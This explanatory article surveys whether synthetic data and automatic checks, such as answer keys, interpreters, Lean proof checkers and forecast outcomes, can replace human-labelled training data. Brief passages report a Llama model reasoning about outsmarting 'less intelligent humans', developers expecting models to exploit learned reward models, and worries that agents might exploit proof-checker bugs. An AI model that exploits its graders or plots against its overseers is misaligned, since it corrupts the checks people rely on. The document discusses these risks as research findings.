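The headline leaves out two things. One is that a new outside item arrives in every round, so a thousand rounds need a thousand items. The other is that a model can avoid collapse and still be badly wrong. Jangjoo and colleagues derive how the model's parameters θ are distributed in the long run, where q is the source of the outside data:

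Probability density of θ ∝ exp(−2m D(q‖θ))

Take a model of a fair coin, and add one real coin flip per round. The formula then makes every estimate of the chance of heads, from 0 to 1, equally likely. The model never settles permanently on "always heads", but at any given moment there is a one in five chance that its estimate is below 10% or above 90%. For a coin whose true chance of heads is p, the typical error is:

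√(p(1 − p) / (2m + 1))

That is about 29 percentage points with one real flip per round and 3.5 with a hundred. Once M is large, generating more synthetic flips doesn't help.

Whether the single flip prevents collapse therefore depends on how collapse is defined. Under the definition used by He and colleagues, a procedure collapses if its long-run error stays above some fixed level no matter how much data each round uses, and the coin model still collapses. The single-flip result also concerns simple distributions such as coin flips and bell curves. Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks work in a very different regime, and Yasser Roudi told Live Science that the next step is to test larger models.

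### Replacing old data or keeping it

Shumailov and colleagues threw away the old data in each round of their bell-curve example, but developers don't have to. He and colleagues compare four ways of running the loop:

| Training data in each round | What earlier research found |
|---|---|
| Only the latest synthetic data | Collapse |
| The original real data and all synthetic data so far | The error stays bounded |
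| The original real data and the latest synthetic data | No collapse if the synthetic share is small |
| New real data and the latest synthetic data | A modest amount of synthetic data helps, but too much hurts |

Keeping the original data prevents the worst drift, but it does not make the synthetic data useful. In the first three rows, all the data comes from one real batch, and resampling that batch can't add facts to it, so a developer would do at least as well by training on the real batch alone.

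New real data change this, because the synthetic data then carry some information from earlier real batches that the developer may no longer have. The synthetic data should still get less weight than the real data. When each round has equal amounts of both, He and colleagues find that the best weight for the real data is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. In the simplest case, estimating an average, the variance of the error then settles at about 62% of what the newest real batch alone would give, compared with 67% if both kinds of data count equally.

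Some research is more pessimistic about small amounts of synthetic data. Keisha and colleagues cite work in which 1% synthetic data was enough to cause "strong model collapse", meaning that larger training sets stop improving the model. This is a real problem, but much milder than gibberish. Live Science reports that no AI system in actual use has suffered model collapse. Two likely reasons are that developers keep their old data and that they seldom train on unfiltered synthetic text.

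### Checking the output instead of adding data

Information from outside the model can come from sources other than human text. Zenil and colleagues give the example of a program that learns chess or Go by playing against itself. It generates all its own games, but the rules, which it can't change, determine who wins. A failed experiment or a sensor reading can correct a model in the same way. Human text may correct very little if it only repeats what the model already represents. By this account, correction depends on something independent of the model that can show it is wrong.

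Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, tested how much such a check can do. They trained a small model on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of a five-by-five matrix, which are five numbers that summarise how the matrix stretches space. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 1% of the true values. When the model gave one answer to each problem, it was correct 20.2% of the time. When it gave 50, at least one was correct 60.4% of the time, but the model often failed to pick out a correct one. The answer it rated most probable was correct only 19.2% of the time.

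They then used the model's answers to train a new model. Even 10 million unchecked answers, 50 times the original training set, produced a worse model than the one that generated them. With a perfect check, accuracy nearly doubled. In a version that Feng and colleagues describe on a conference poster, the first model generated 12 million answers and the check kept about a fifth of them. By a looser standard of 2%, the first model was correct 67% of the time and the new one 95%.

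No person labelled any of this, but the check worked by calculating the true eigenvalues, which the researchers could have given to the new model directly. The experiment therefore shows how much good material a model's output can contain, but not that filtering is the easiest way to get it. Filtering saves more work when checking an answer is easier than producing one, as with Wei's example of a working website.

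Most checks are imperfect, so Feng and colleagues also worked out how good a check has to be. Let φ be the chance that the verifier keeps a correct answer and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. Their measure of verifier quality is:

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

The theorem assumes that each question has two possible answers and that synthetic data is unlimited. The new model ends up perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate is below a threshold, p*, and gets every answer wrong if the error rate is above it. The threshold depends on the verifier: p* is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0.5 for one that keeps answers at random.

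The rule amounts to a majority vote among the answers the verifier keeps. Suppose a generator gives 1,000 answers and 600 are wrong. A verifier that keeps 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones will pass 360 correct and 180 wrong. Its p* is 0.75, above the error rate of 0.6, so most of the answers it keeps are correct. If it keeps 70% of the wrong answers instead, it will pass 420 of them. Its p* then falls to 0.56, below the error rate, and most of the answers it keeps are wrong.

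In the eigenvalue experiment, the researchers weakened the check by letting through wrong answers at random. The new model started to outperform the generator when p* reached about 0.65, so the check was still passing roughly 54% of the wrong answers, and only about a third of the training examples would have been correct. The errors probably cancelled out to some extent, even though most examples were wrong, because eigenvalues can be wrong in many different ways. Errors can't cancel out when there is only one possible wrong answer.

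A stronger model is not always a better verifier. In a second experiment, Llama-2 wrote summaries of news articles, and the researchers tested several ways of selecting which ones to train on. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but using it to select them worked about as badly as selecting at random. Using Llama-2 itself worked better, apparently because it tended to select easy examples and had many articles to select from that were not in its original training set. The best method compared each summary with one written by a professional. Training on the top eighth worked better than training on all of the professional summaries, so the human-written summaries were still needed, but they were more useful for checking than for imitation.

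### What happens when the verifier is slightly wrong

Filtering can cause a problem that appears only after many rounds. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a verifier that accepts outputs close to its own estimate of the correct answer. Filtering reduces the model's variance, because the verifier rejects outputs far from that estimate, but it also adds bias, because the remaining outputs lean towards the estimate. The variance falls quickly, so the model improves at first. In the long run, it converges on the verifier's estimate, whether or not that estimate is correct.

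Suppose, for example, that a model is estimating a single number whose true value is 2.0, and that training on a little real data gives it an estimate of 1.5. In each round, the model generates many values from a bell curve centred on its estimate, with a standard deviation of 1. A verifier centred on 2.3 then filters them. A strict verifier might accept only values within 1 of its centre, and a lenient one values within 2. The model takes the average of the accepted values as its next estimate.

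| Round | Strict filter | Lenient filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 2.07 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 2.23 | 1.86 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 1.96 |
| 4 | 2.29 | 2.04 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 2.25 |

Both filters move the model toward the truth and then past it, to 2.3. Their strictness affects only how soon it gets there. Here the final error of 0.3 is still smaller than the initial 0.5, but the developer would have done better to stop early. A model that started at 1.9 would have ended up less accurate than it began.

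Yi and colleagues found similar early gains, followed by a plateau, in two less artificial tests. In one, they trained an image generator on 500 pictures of handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on the best 10% of its own pictures, as judged by a second network. It reached 21.2 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for the same kind of generator trained on all 60,000 real pictures. But the strongest judge had been trained on those 60,000 pictures, so the generator was learning from them indirectly. With weaker judges, the gains stopped early or reversed. In the other test, a small language model learning to summarise news improved for several rounds and then levelled off. The proof covers only linear regression, where there is one true set of parameters to find, and the researchers doubt that this is the case for natural language.

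The strictest verifier is not always the best one, even when it has no bias. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, October 2026) shows this for linear regression, using a verifier that has access to the exact truth and accepts any answer within a chosen distance of it. Reducing that distance makes the accepted answers more accurate, but there are fewer of them, and they may no longer be typical. When retraining updates only some of the model's parameters, as fine-tuning methods that use less compute do, reducing the distance can first lower the error and then raise it.

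Some randomness in the model's answers also helps. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time will pass a strict check only on questions it already gets right, so it learns little from the filtered answers. If its answers vary more, it can learn from the occasional correct answer to a question it usually gets wrong. GRPO also needs varied answers. With enough accepted answers and a strict enough limit, the squared error inherited from the original model scales with the fourth power of the ratio of the limit to the spread of the answers. When retraining updates every parameter, halving the limit can cut this part of the error by a factor of 16. Too much randomness is harmful because it leaves few acceptable answers and adds error of its own.

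Sheen and Zhou also tried this on real data, in which people had rated the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5. "A man is playing a guitar" and "A man is playing a trumpet" score about 1.7. The researchers added random noise to a simple model's predictions of the scores and kept those close enough to the human ratings. They tried 11 limits on how far a prediction could be from the human rating, and one in the middle worked best. When they kept the number of accepted examples the same, a tight limit worked best, which suggests that strict limits had done worse mainly because they left too little data. The human ratings also contain errors, which may explain part of the pattern.

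### Random error and bias

The eigenvalue check passed wrong answers at random and still produced a better model, whereas the verifier centred on 2.3 made a smaller but consistent mistake and the model inherited all of it. For a simple average of N checked examples:

Expected squared error = bias² + variance / N

Suppose individual verdicts vary with a standard deviation of 1. Without bias, the typical error is 0.1 after 100 examples and 0.01 after 10,000. With a bias of 0.3, it is 0.32 after 100 examples and 0.30 after 10,000. The additional 9,900 examples mostly narrow the spread of estimates around the wrong number. Random error still matters because averaging it away takes more data, and in Feng and colleagues' theorem too much of it reverses the result. But a developer can reduce random error by collecting more of the same data, which doesn't reduce bias.

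People and machines make both kinds of mistake:

| Verifier | Random error | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors writing an exam key | One of them misreads a question | They all learned the same false fact |
| Radiologist grading a knee | The same X-ray gets a 2 one day and a 3 the next | The scale leaves out a cause of pain |
| Sleep tracker | The sensor misses a few readings | It records lying still as sleep |
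| Software tests | A test sometimes fails because the computer is busy | No test covers a particular fault |

Grounded feedback therefore has no automatic advantage here. A panel of doctors with varied training may be less biased than a badly designed sensor, even if the sensor's readings are far more consistent. A faultless proof checker will still accept a proof of a statement other than the one intended.

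A verifier's overall accuracy does not show whether its mistakes are scattered or concentrated on a few questions. A verifier that checks 100 answers to each of 100 medical questions with 98% accuracy gives 200 wrong verdicts. If these are scattered evenly, each question has two wrong verdicts and 98 correct ones, and a model can learn the right answer to every question. If they all fall on two questions about particular drugs, the model will learn the right answers to the other 98 questions but be confidently wrong about those two.

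Repeating the check will not find the bias either. If several radiologists grade the same knee, their disagreement gives an estimate of the random error, but they may all agree because they use the same scale. Patients' reports of pain, a different kind of evidence, showed what the scale had missed. The verifier's acceptance rate can also mislead. In the one-number example, the strict filter accepts 54% of the model's values at the start, about 66% when the estimate reaches the true value of 2.0, and 68% when it has moved on to 2.3. A developer who watched only that rate would see steady progress, and would need a separate measurement of the true value to learn that the move past 2.0 was a mistake.

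## Where have automatic checks already replaced human labels?

Go is one of the few subjects where the verifier, the rules of the game, has neither random error nor bias. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind used these rules to train AlphaGo Zero without any human games.

An earlier version, AlphaGo, had begun by imitating strong players, and in 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. For each position, its neural network produced a probability p(a) for every move a and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations guided by the network, which gave it a better set of probabilities, π(a). When the game ended, the rules supplied the true result z, either −1 or +1. Apart from a small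 penalty on large parameters, training reduced this quantity:

Loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

The first term trains the forecast v to match the game's real result, and the second trains the network's initial probabilities to match those from the simulations. Much of the training signal therefore came from the program itself, but the simulations depended on v, which the results of finished games kept correcting.

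AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself over three days, then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human experts' moves. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within a day of training. This is good evidence for the ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe, at least in Go.

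AlphaGo Zero did not need people for two of the four jobs of human-verified data, providing content and grading. The rules of Go defined the goal, and a match was enough to audit the program. Few other tasks define success as completely as Go does.

### Reasoning trained on an answer key

The Chinese company DeepSeek applied a similar method to mathematics and code when it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model released alongside R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained its pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, without first showing it worked solutions. A rule compared the final answer to each mathematics problem with the answer key, and a compiler ran programs against tests. Rules also checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required markers, but nothing scored the reasoning itself.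 DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for this training because it expected the model to exploit them.

The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 hard questions with whole-number answers from 0 to 999. Average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0% in the first report, and to 77.9% in the version *Nature* published that September. Taking the most common of many answers to each question raised accuracy to 86.7%. Responses also grew much longer during training, and the model began to go back over its own steps and try other approaches, although nobody had demonstrated this to it at this stage.

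The answer checks removed the need for worked solutions and human graders, but people still had to write the problems, answer keys and tests. The starting model had also learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, with extra mathematics and code, so it had been trained on many worked solutions before the first reward.

The reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched languages partway through. For R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand readable examples at the start of training and a reward for keeping to one language, although the language reward slightly lowered accuracy. Checking answers against a key could not show whether the more readable reasoning was worth the lower accuracy, because that check doesn't measure readability.

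### A model that sets its own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues removed the problem set as well in *Absolute Zero* (2025). One language model both proposes small programming tasks and solves them, and a Python interpreter, the software that runs Python programs, does the checking. Each task starts from a program, an input and the output that the program gives. Take a program that doubles every number in a list, with the input 1, 2, 3 and the output 2, 4, 6. The model could get three kinds of task from it:

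- predict the output from the program and the input
- find an input that makes the program give that output
- write the program from examples of inputs and outputs

The interpreter first runs each proposed program to confirm that it works and gives the same result every time. It later runs the solver's answer where that is needed, so any input that produces 2, 4, 6 counts as correct. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of attempts that succeed:

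Proposer's reward = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

A task earns 0.875 if one in eight attempts succeeds, and nothing if every attempt succeeds or the task is impossible. This scoring automatically selects for difficulty, which other developers do by filtering their problems.

The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter coding model, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, this way. Its average score across code and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model of its size, which was trained on problems that people had collected, scored 1.8 points lower. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although every training task was about code.

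The interpreter thus replaced the human answer key, and the model wrote the problems itself. People still chose the three kinds of task, and the model had already learned to program from human code. People also had reason to keep auditing the output, because in a run with a Llama model the researchers found reasoning about outsmarting other machines and less intelligent humans, which a Python interpreter would not reject.

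### What people confirmed about the Riemann proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic.

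A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof file. Several independently written checkers, in different programming languages, then accepted that file. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one checker took less than 28 minutes. Sutherland used Anthropic's coding agent to run the checks, but the checkers determined whether the proof passed.

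In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike in 2026 of bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check on every proof, and in alternative kernels. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner had seen no agent try this unless asked to. Breitner responded by writing a checker with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. This checker was one of those that accepted Alpöge's file.

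These checks establish only that the code proves some statement, so people have to confirm that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, shows how easily that statement can be wrong. It writes Fermat's Last Theorem in two lines of Lean: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

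People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made a theorem easier would be more dangerous. Xena also looks at 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. OpenAI never said that the code did, but a reader who saw only that it passed could easily assume so.

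Specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted the details of the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before the proof was written. The statement belongs to Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports on the project that added it. The statement is that every number s at which the zeta function is zero, other than −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. It also excludes s = 1, where the function has no value in ordinary mathematics but Lean has to assign one. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the library's wording exactly. Because the statement was older than the proof, nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof work.

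Other theorems take far more reading to check that they are stated correctly. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a result about the building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, including definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. Xena had not met anyone who had carefully checked those 26 definitions, and considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is right.

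The proof checkers thus took over nearly all the grading, which would otherwise have required people to referee 17 million lines. People still set the goal and audited the statement. Understanding the result is also left to people, and the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to mathematicians explaining the proof's new ideas.

### Gains from random rewards

A higher score after training does not show that the model learned from accurate rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues tested this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, with rewards that were partly or wholly useless. They measured the gain on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

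| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular: rewards were random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the right format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did, but they mostly failed to help models from two other families, Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

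Shao and colleagues explain this by pointing out that the Qwen model often works through a mathematics problem by writing Python code, even though nothing runs the code, and is more accurate when it does. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to more than 90%, even when the rewards were random.

A random reward should not favour any behaviour, since its effects cancel out over many answers. But GRPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability, commonly to 20% either way. A token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 1. Likely tokens therefore have more room to rise, and training strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. When the researchers removed the limit, random rewards no longer produced reliable gains.

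Wu, Zhang and colleagues offered another explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which is that Qwen had very probably seen MATH-500 in pretraining. When they gave the same Qwen model the first 60% of each question, it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's rate fell to zero. The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, and on those only correct rewards brought steady improvement.

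Both explanations can be true, and in either case the reward drew out something the model had picked up from earlier text. This weakens many RLVR results from 2025 that relied on Qwen models and familiar benchmarks, though results on the fresh problems show that the check still has some use.

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), Qi, Baby and colleagues measured how much an outside check adds when memory is little help. They used puzzles in which the solver has to work out who is a knight, who always tells the truth, and who is a knave, who always lies. A program generates each puzzle along with its unique solution. They trained Google's Gemma 3 4B on puzzles with two or three people, using either the model's own verdicts on its answers or the true solutions, and tested it on puzzles with up to eight people.

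| Training | All puzzles | 6–8 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 10.3% |
| One round with its own verdicts | 40.7% | 17.5% |
| One round with the true solutions | 46.6% | 21.4% |
| One round with its own verdicts, then one with the true solutions | 53.2% | 30.2% |

More elaborate self-grading reached 44.8% on all puzzles, while the best result with true solutions was 53.3%. Self-grading therefore gave the model about 60% of the gain it could get from true solutions. A model with one billion parameters gained almost nothing from grading itself, while one with 12 billion reached 52.8%, against 53.6% with true solutions. The larger model needed several compute-intensive rounds of criticism and revision to do so. The outside check may therefore matter less for a stronger model on problems it can nearly solve. Qi and colleagues still conclude that a model's own feedback is no general substitute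 for a verifiable reward.

### New abilities or better odds?

If a reward mostly draws out what human text has already taught, it replaces human graders but not human content. Yue, Chen and colleagues argued for roughly this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared models before and after RLVR by giving them many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

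pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model starts with a 2% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises its chance on the first to 60% but lowers its chance on the second to zero. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2% to 30%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, its average chance of solving a problem at least once falls from 99% to about 50%, because it never solves the second.

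Yue and colleagues repeatedly found that the trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and passed them as attempts increased. In one comparison on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the original model solved every problem the trained one did and four more. The researchers concluded that RLVR made models better at finding solutions already within reach but narrowed the range of what they tried. Learning from a stronger model's written reasoning, by contrast, extended that range.

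One objection is that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by luck. Someone guessing at random 1,024 times on an AIME problem would have a 64% chance of being right at least once. Yue and colleagues had read the reasoning on some of the hardest problems and found at least one valid solution for most of them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues counted an attempt only if its answer was right and a verifying model accepted its reasoning. By this measure, the trained model beat the base model on the AIME problems at every number of attempts. The measure fits the question better, though it depends on another model's judgement of the reasoning.

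Other replies changed the training. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks. The trained model solved some logic puzzles that the original failed no matter how many attempts it had. The range of problems the model could solve grew least where the original was already strong, as in much of mathematics, which Yue and colleagues had studied. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, used invented operations on strings of letters, which pretraining could not have covered. Rewarding a model that knew each operation separately for correctly applying two in a row also made it better at longer chains. Training it to imitate correct examples of the same tasks did not.

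The replies show that outcome rewards can add abilities, mostly by combining older ones, and that the short training runs of early 2025 were a poor guide to how far such training can go. No human text contained the Riemann proof, so even if training only brings out what a model has already learned, that can include combinations no person had found. But nobody has published an experiment that separates the rewards' contribution to that proof from that of the mathematics Claude had read.

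### A trained grader against human-written scripts

Automatic checks can take a lot of human work. To train an agent that operates a computer, someone usually has to write a script for each task. The script inspects the machine afterwards, for instance to see if the right file exists. In *RLAnything*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to do without these scripts by training a reward model to score each step while the agent works.

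In the full system, the agent's reward for step i combines both sources:

Rᵢ = O + (S₁ + S₂ + S₃) / 3

O is the script's result for the whole attempt, +1 for success and −1 for failure. The three S values are the reward model's separate ratings of that step, also +1 or −1. A step with three +1 ratings scores 2 in a successful attempt and 0 in a failed one. A step with three −1 ratings in a failed attempt scores −2. The reward model is trained at the same time. Its reward for each rating is the step's score times that rating, Rᵢ × S, which is higher when the rating matches the outcome and the other ratings. A third model adjusts task difficulty to suit the agent.

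The full system improved the performance of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model that can read screenshots, on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. The model's success rate rose from 40.4% to 52.1% on kinds of task included in the training, and from 16.1% to 21.3% on kinds left out.

Wang and colleagues then trained an agent on the reward model's scores alone, and it did better than one trained on the scripts' verdicts alone. This is surprising, because even the trained reward model correctly predicted success or failure only about 60% of the time. The agent probably did better because it received more scores. The script gives one verdict on an attempt of up to 30 steps, while the reward model scores each step. On individual steps, the reward model agreed with a stronger model's verdicts about 91% of the time.

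The result does not show that a model can replace scripts from the start, because the reward model learned from the scripts' verdicts and the researchers used scripts again to measure the final success rate. The experiment supports saving work by having people write scripts for some tasks and using a grader trained on them to cover many more. It does not settle whether such a grader stays reliable on tasks very different from the scripted ones. The scripts can also be wrong, just as a test suite can pass a faulty program.

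### Tasks without a check

Training on checkable tasks would save the most human labeling if it also improved work that no program can check. Absolute Zero's gains in mathematics from coding tasks are encouraging, but answers in mathematics can also be checked automatically. DeepSeek's results are less encouraging. Answer checks made its model good at mathematics, but it still became a pleasant assistant mainly through training on people's preferences. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model estimates which of two answers people would prefer, R1-Zero scored 24.7%. R1 scored 62.1% shortly before its final stage of training, which added rewards based on human preferences, and 87.6% after it. Its AIME accuracy rose by less than two points over the same stage.

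In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Part of their evidence comes from a project in which AI agents carried out open-ended research and wrote papers that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. Kapoor and colleagues describe these as first results and plan to repeat the test with newer models.

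Ten days later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that models were also getting better at tasks that are hard to score. Models still performed poorly on some of these tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

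The two findings are compatible. If success rose from 40% to 90% on checkable tasks and from 5% to 15% on open-ended ones, models would be improving at both while the gap more than doubled. Improvement on open-ended tasks doesn't prove transfer from checkable ones, because developers also train their models on human demonstrations and preferences, and a larger pretrained model may be better at everything. To isolate transfer, a developer would have to train one copy of a model only on checkable tasks and have experts compare its open-ended work with that of a copy without this training, not knowing which was which. Every round of such a test would need experts, just as METR's evaluations needed its staff and the papers needed reviewers.

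## Can a model learn from how real events turn out?

The answers to questions about future events become known in time, without an expert having to supply them. Forecasting could therefore extend outcome training beyond mathematics and code to elections, prices and court cases. For example, a developer might show a model only articles published before 1 June and ask for the probability that a court will block a merger by 30 June. Once the court has ruled or the deadline has passed, the developer scores the forecast, and reinforcement learning strengthens the reasoning that led to better scores. The developer can also use past events, as long as no information from after the cutoff reaches the model.

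Forecasts suit GRPO better than sleep advice does because a forecast usually doesn't affect the event it predicts, so a single outcome, such as a court ruling, can be used to score all 64 answers in a group.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

The choice of score affects whether a model learns to give accurate probabilities. Suppose the reward were the probability that the model had given to whatever happened. For an event with a true chance of 70%, a forecast of 70% would earn 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a forecast of 100% would earn 0.70, so the model would learn to claim certainty.

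Two common scores avoid this. If p is the forecast, and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not:

Log score = y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

Brier score = (p − y)²

A higher log score is better, and so is a lower Brier score, which developers turn into a reward by putting a minus sign in front. If the true chance is q, the Brier score averages (p − q)² + q(1 − q). No forecaster can remove the second part, which comes from chance, and the first part is zero only when p equals q. The average log score also peaks at p = q. Statisticians call such scores strictly proper. For an event with a 70% chance, they work out as follows:

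| Forecast | Average log score | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | 0.25 |
| 70% | −0.61 | 0.21 |
| 90% | −0.76 | 0.25 |
| 99% | −1.39 | 0.29 |

As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes, a forecaster with no skill can always get a Brier score of 0.25 by answering 50% to every question.

The honest forecast of 70% scores better than an overconfident 90% only on average. The 90% forecast scores better when the event happens, which is seven times in ten, but it scores so much worse the other three times that its average is worse.

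### Drift towards 0% and 100%

Standard GRPO can erase that difference in size, because it divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For example, a group might contain two forecasts, 70% and 90%, scored by the negative Brier score. The 90% forecast scores 0.08 higher than the other if the event happens and 0.32 lower if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, the 70% forecast has the higher average score. After the division, however, the higher-scoring forecast gets an advantage of +1 and the other −1, whether or not the event happens. The 90% forecast scores higher seven times in ten, so training favours it.

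Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derive the general rule for large groups:

Probability that training rewards ∝ true probability of the outcome / spread of the rewards if that outcome occurs

When a large group of forecasts is split evenly between 70% and 90%, the spread of their scores is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.16 if it doesn't. Training then pushes the model as if the true chance were about 90%.

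Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had already encountered the problem in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. After standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many at exactly 0 or 1. The model gave a probability of 0.000 that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event with Emmanuel Macron. When the researchers removed the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%.

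Extreme forecasts can be right, because some events are nearly certain, so those shares don't measure the damage. Ye and colleagues measured it by training the same model with and without the division. The division made the probabilities steadily worse under both scores but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely came true, so a developer who tracked only that accuracy would have missed the problem.

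### Five thousand questions from the news

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They froze a collection of English-language news at a cutoff date and generated yes-or-no questions about events due in the following days or weeks. The training set had 5,120 questions, with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. They tested the model on 500 more generated questions and on 293 that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting website. All test forecasts were dated February 2025 or later.

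For each training question, the model reasoned its way to four separate probabilities. The researchers kept these between 0.001 and 0.999, because a wrong forecast of 0 or 1 would give a log score of minus infinity. GRPO then compared the four log scores without dividing by their standard deviation. The researchers fixed the procedure in advance and didn't use results to choose among several versions of the model.

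They also measured calibration error. This sorts forecasts into ten bands by stated probability, compares the average forecast in each band with the share of events that happened, and averages the gaps. These were the results on Metaculus, with a constant forecast of 50% for comparison:

| Forecaster | Log score | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | −0.69 | 0.250 | – |
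| Qwen3-32B | −0.72 | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | −0.70 | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-235B, about seven times larger | −0.68 | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | −0.57 | 0.179 | 0.104 |

On the generated questions, training lowered the Brier score from 0.243 to 0.198 and the calibration error from 0.173 to 0.060. The larger model had a Brier score of 0.226 on the same questions.

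The 27% improvement in the Brier score is impressive, as is a smaller model beating a much larger one, but the starting point was very low. Qwen3-32B had almost no skill by its Brier score, and by its log score it did worse than always predicting 50%.

Much of the gain could also come from better calibration, without the model knowing any more about the events. Shifting every forecast by the average error in its probability band lowers the Brier score by at least the square of the calibration error. For the original Qwen3-32B, that is about 0.047, which would bring its score to 0.20. That would beat the larger model and close about 70% of the gap to the trained one. The estimate is generous because it uses the test outcomes to calculate the shifts. A fair comparison would fit the correction on the training questions, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of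 the field, recommends testing proper-score training against a separate calibrator in this way. Turtel and colleagues compared their model only with prompting and with combining several forecasts.

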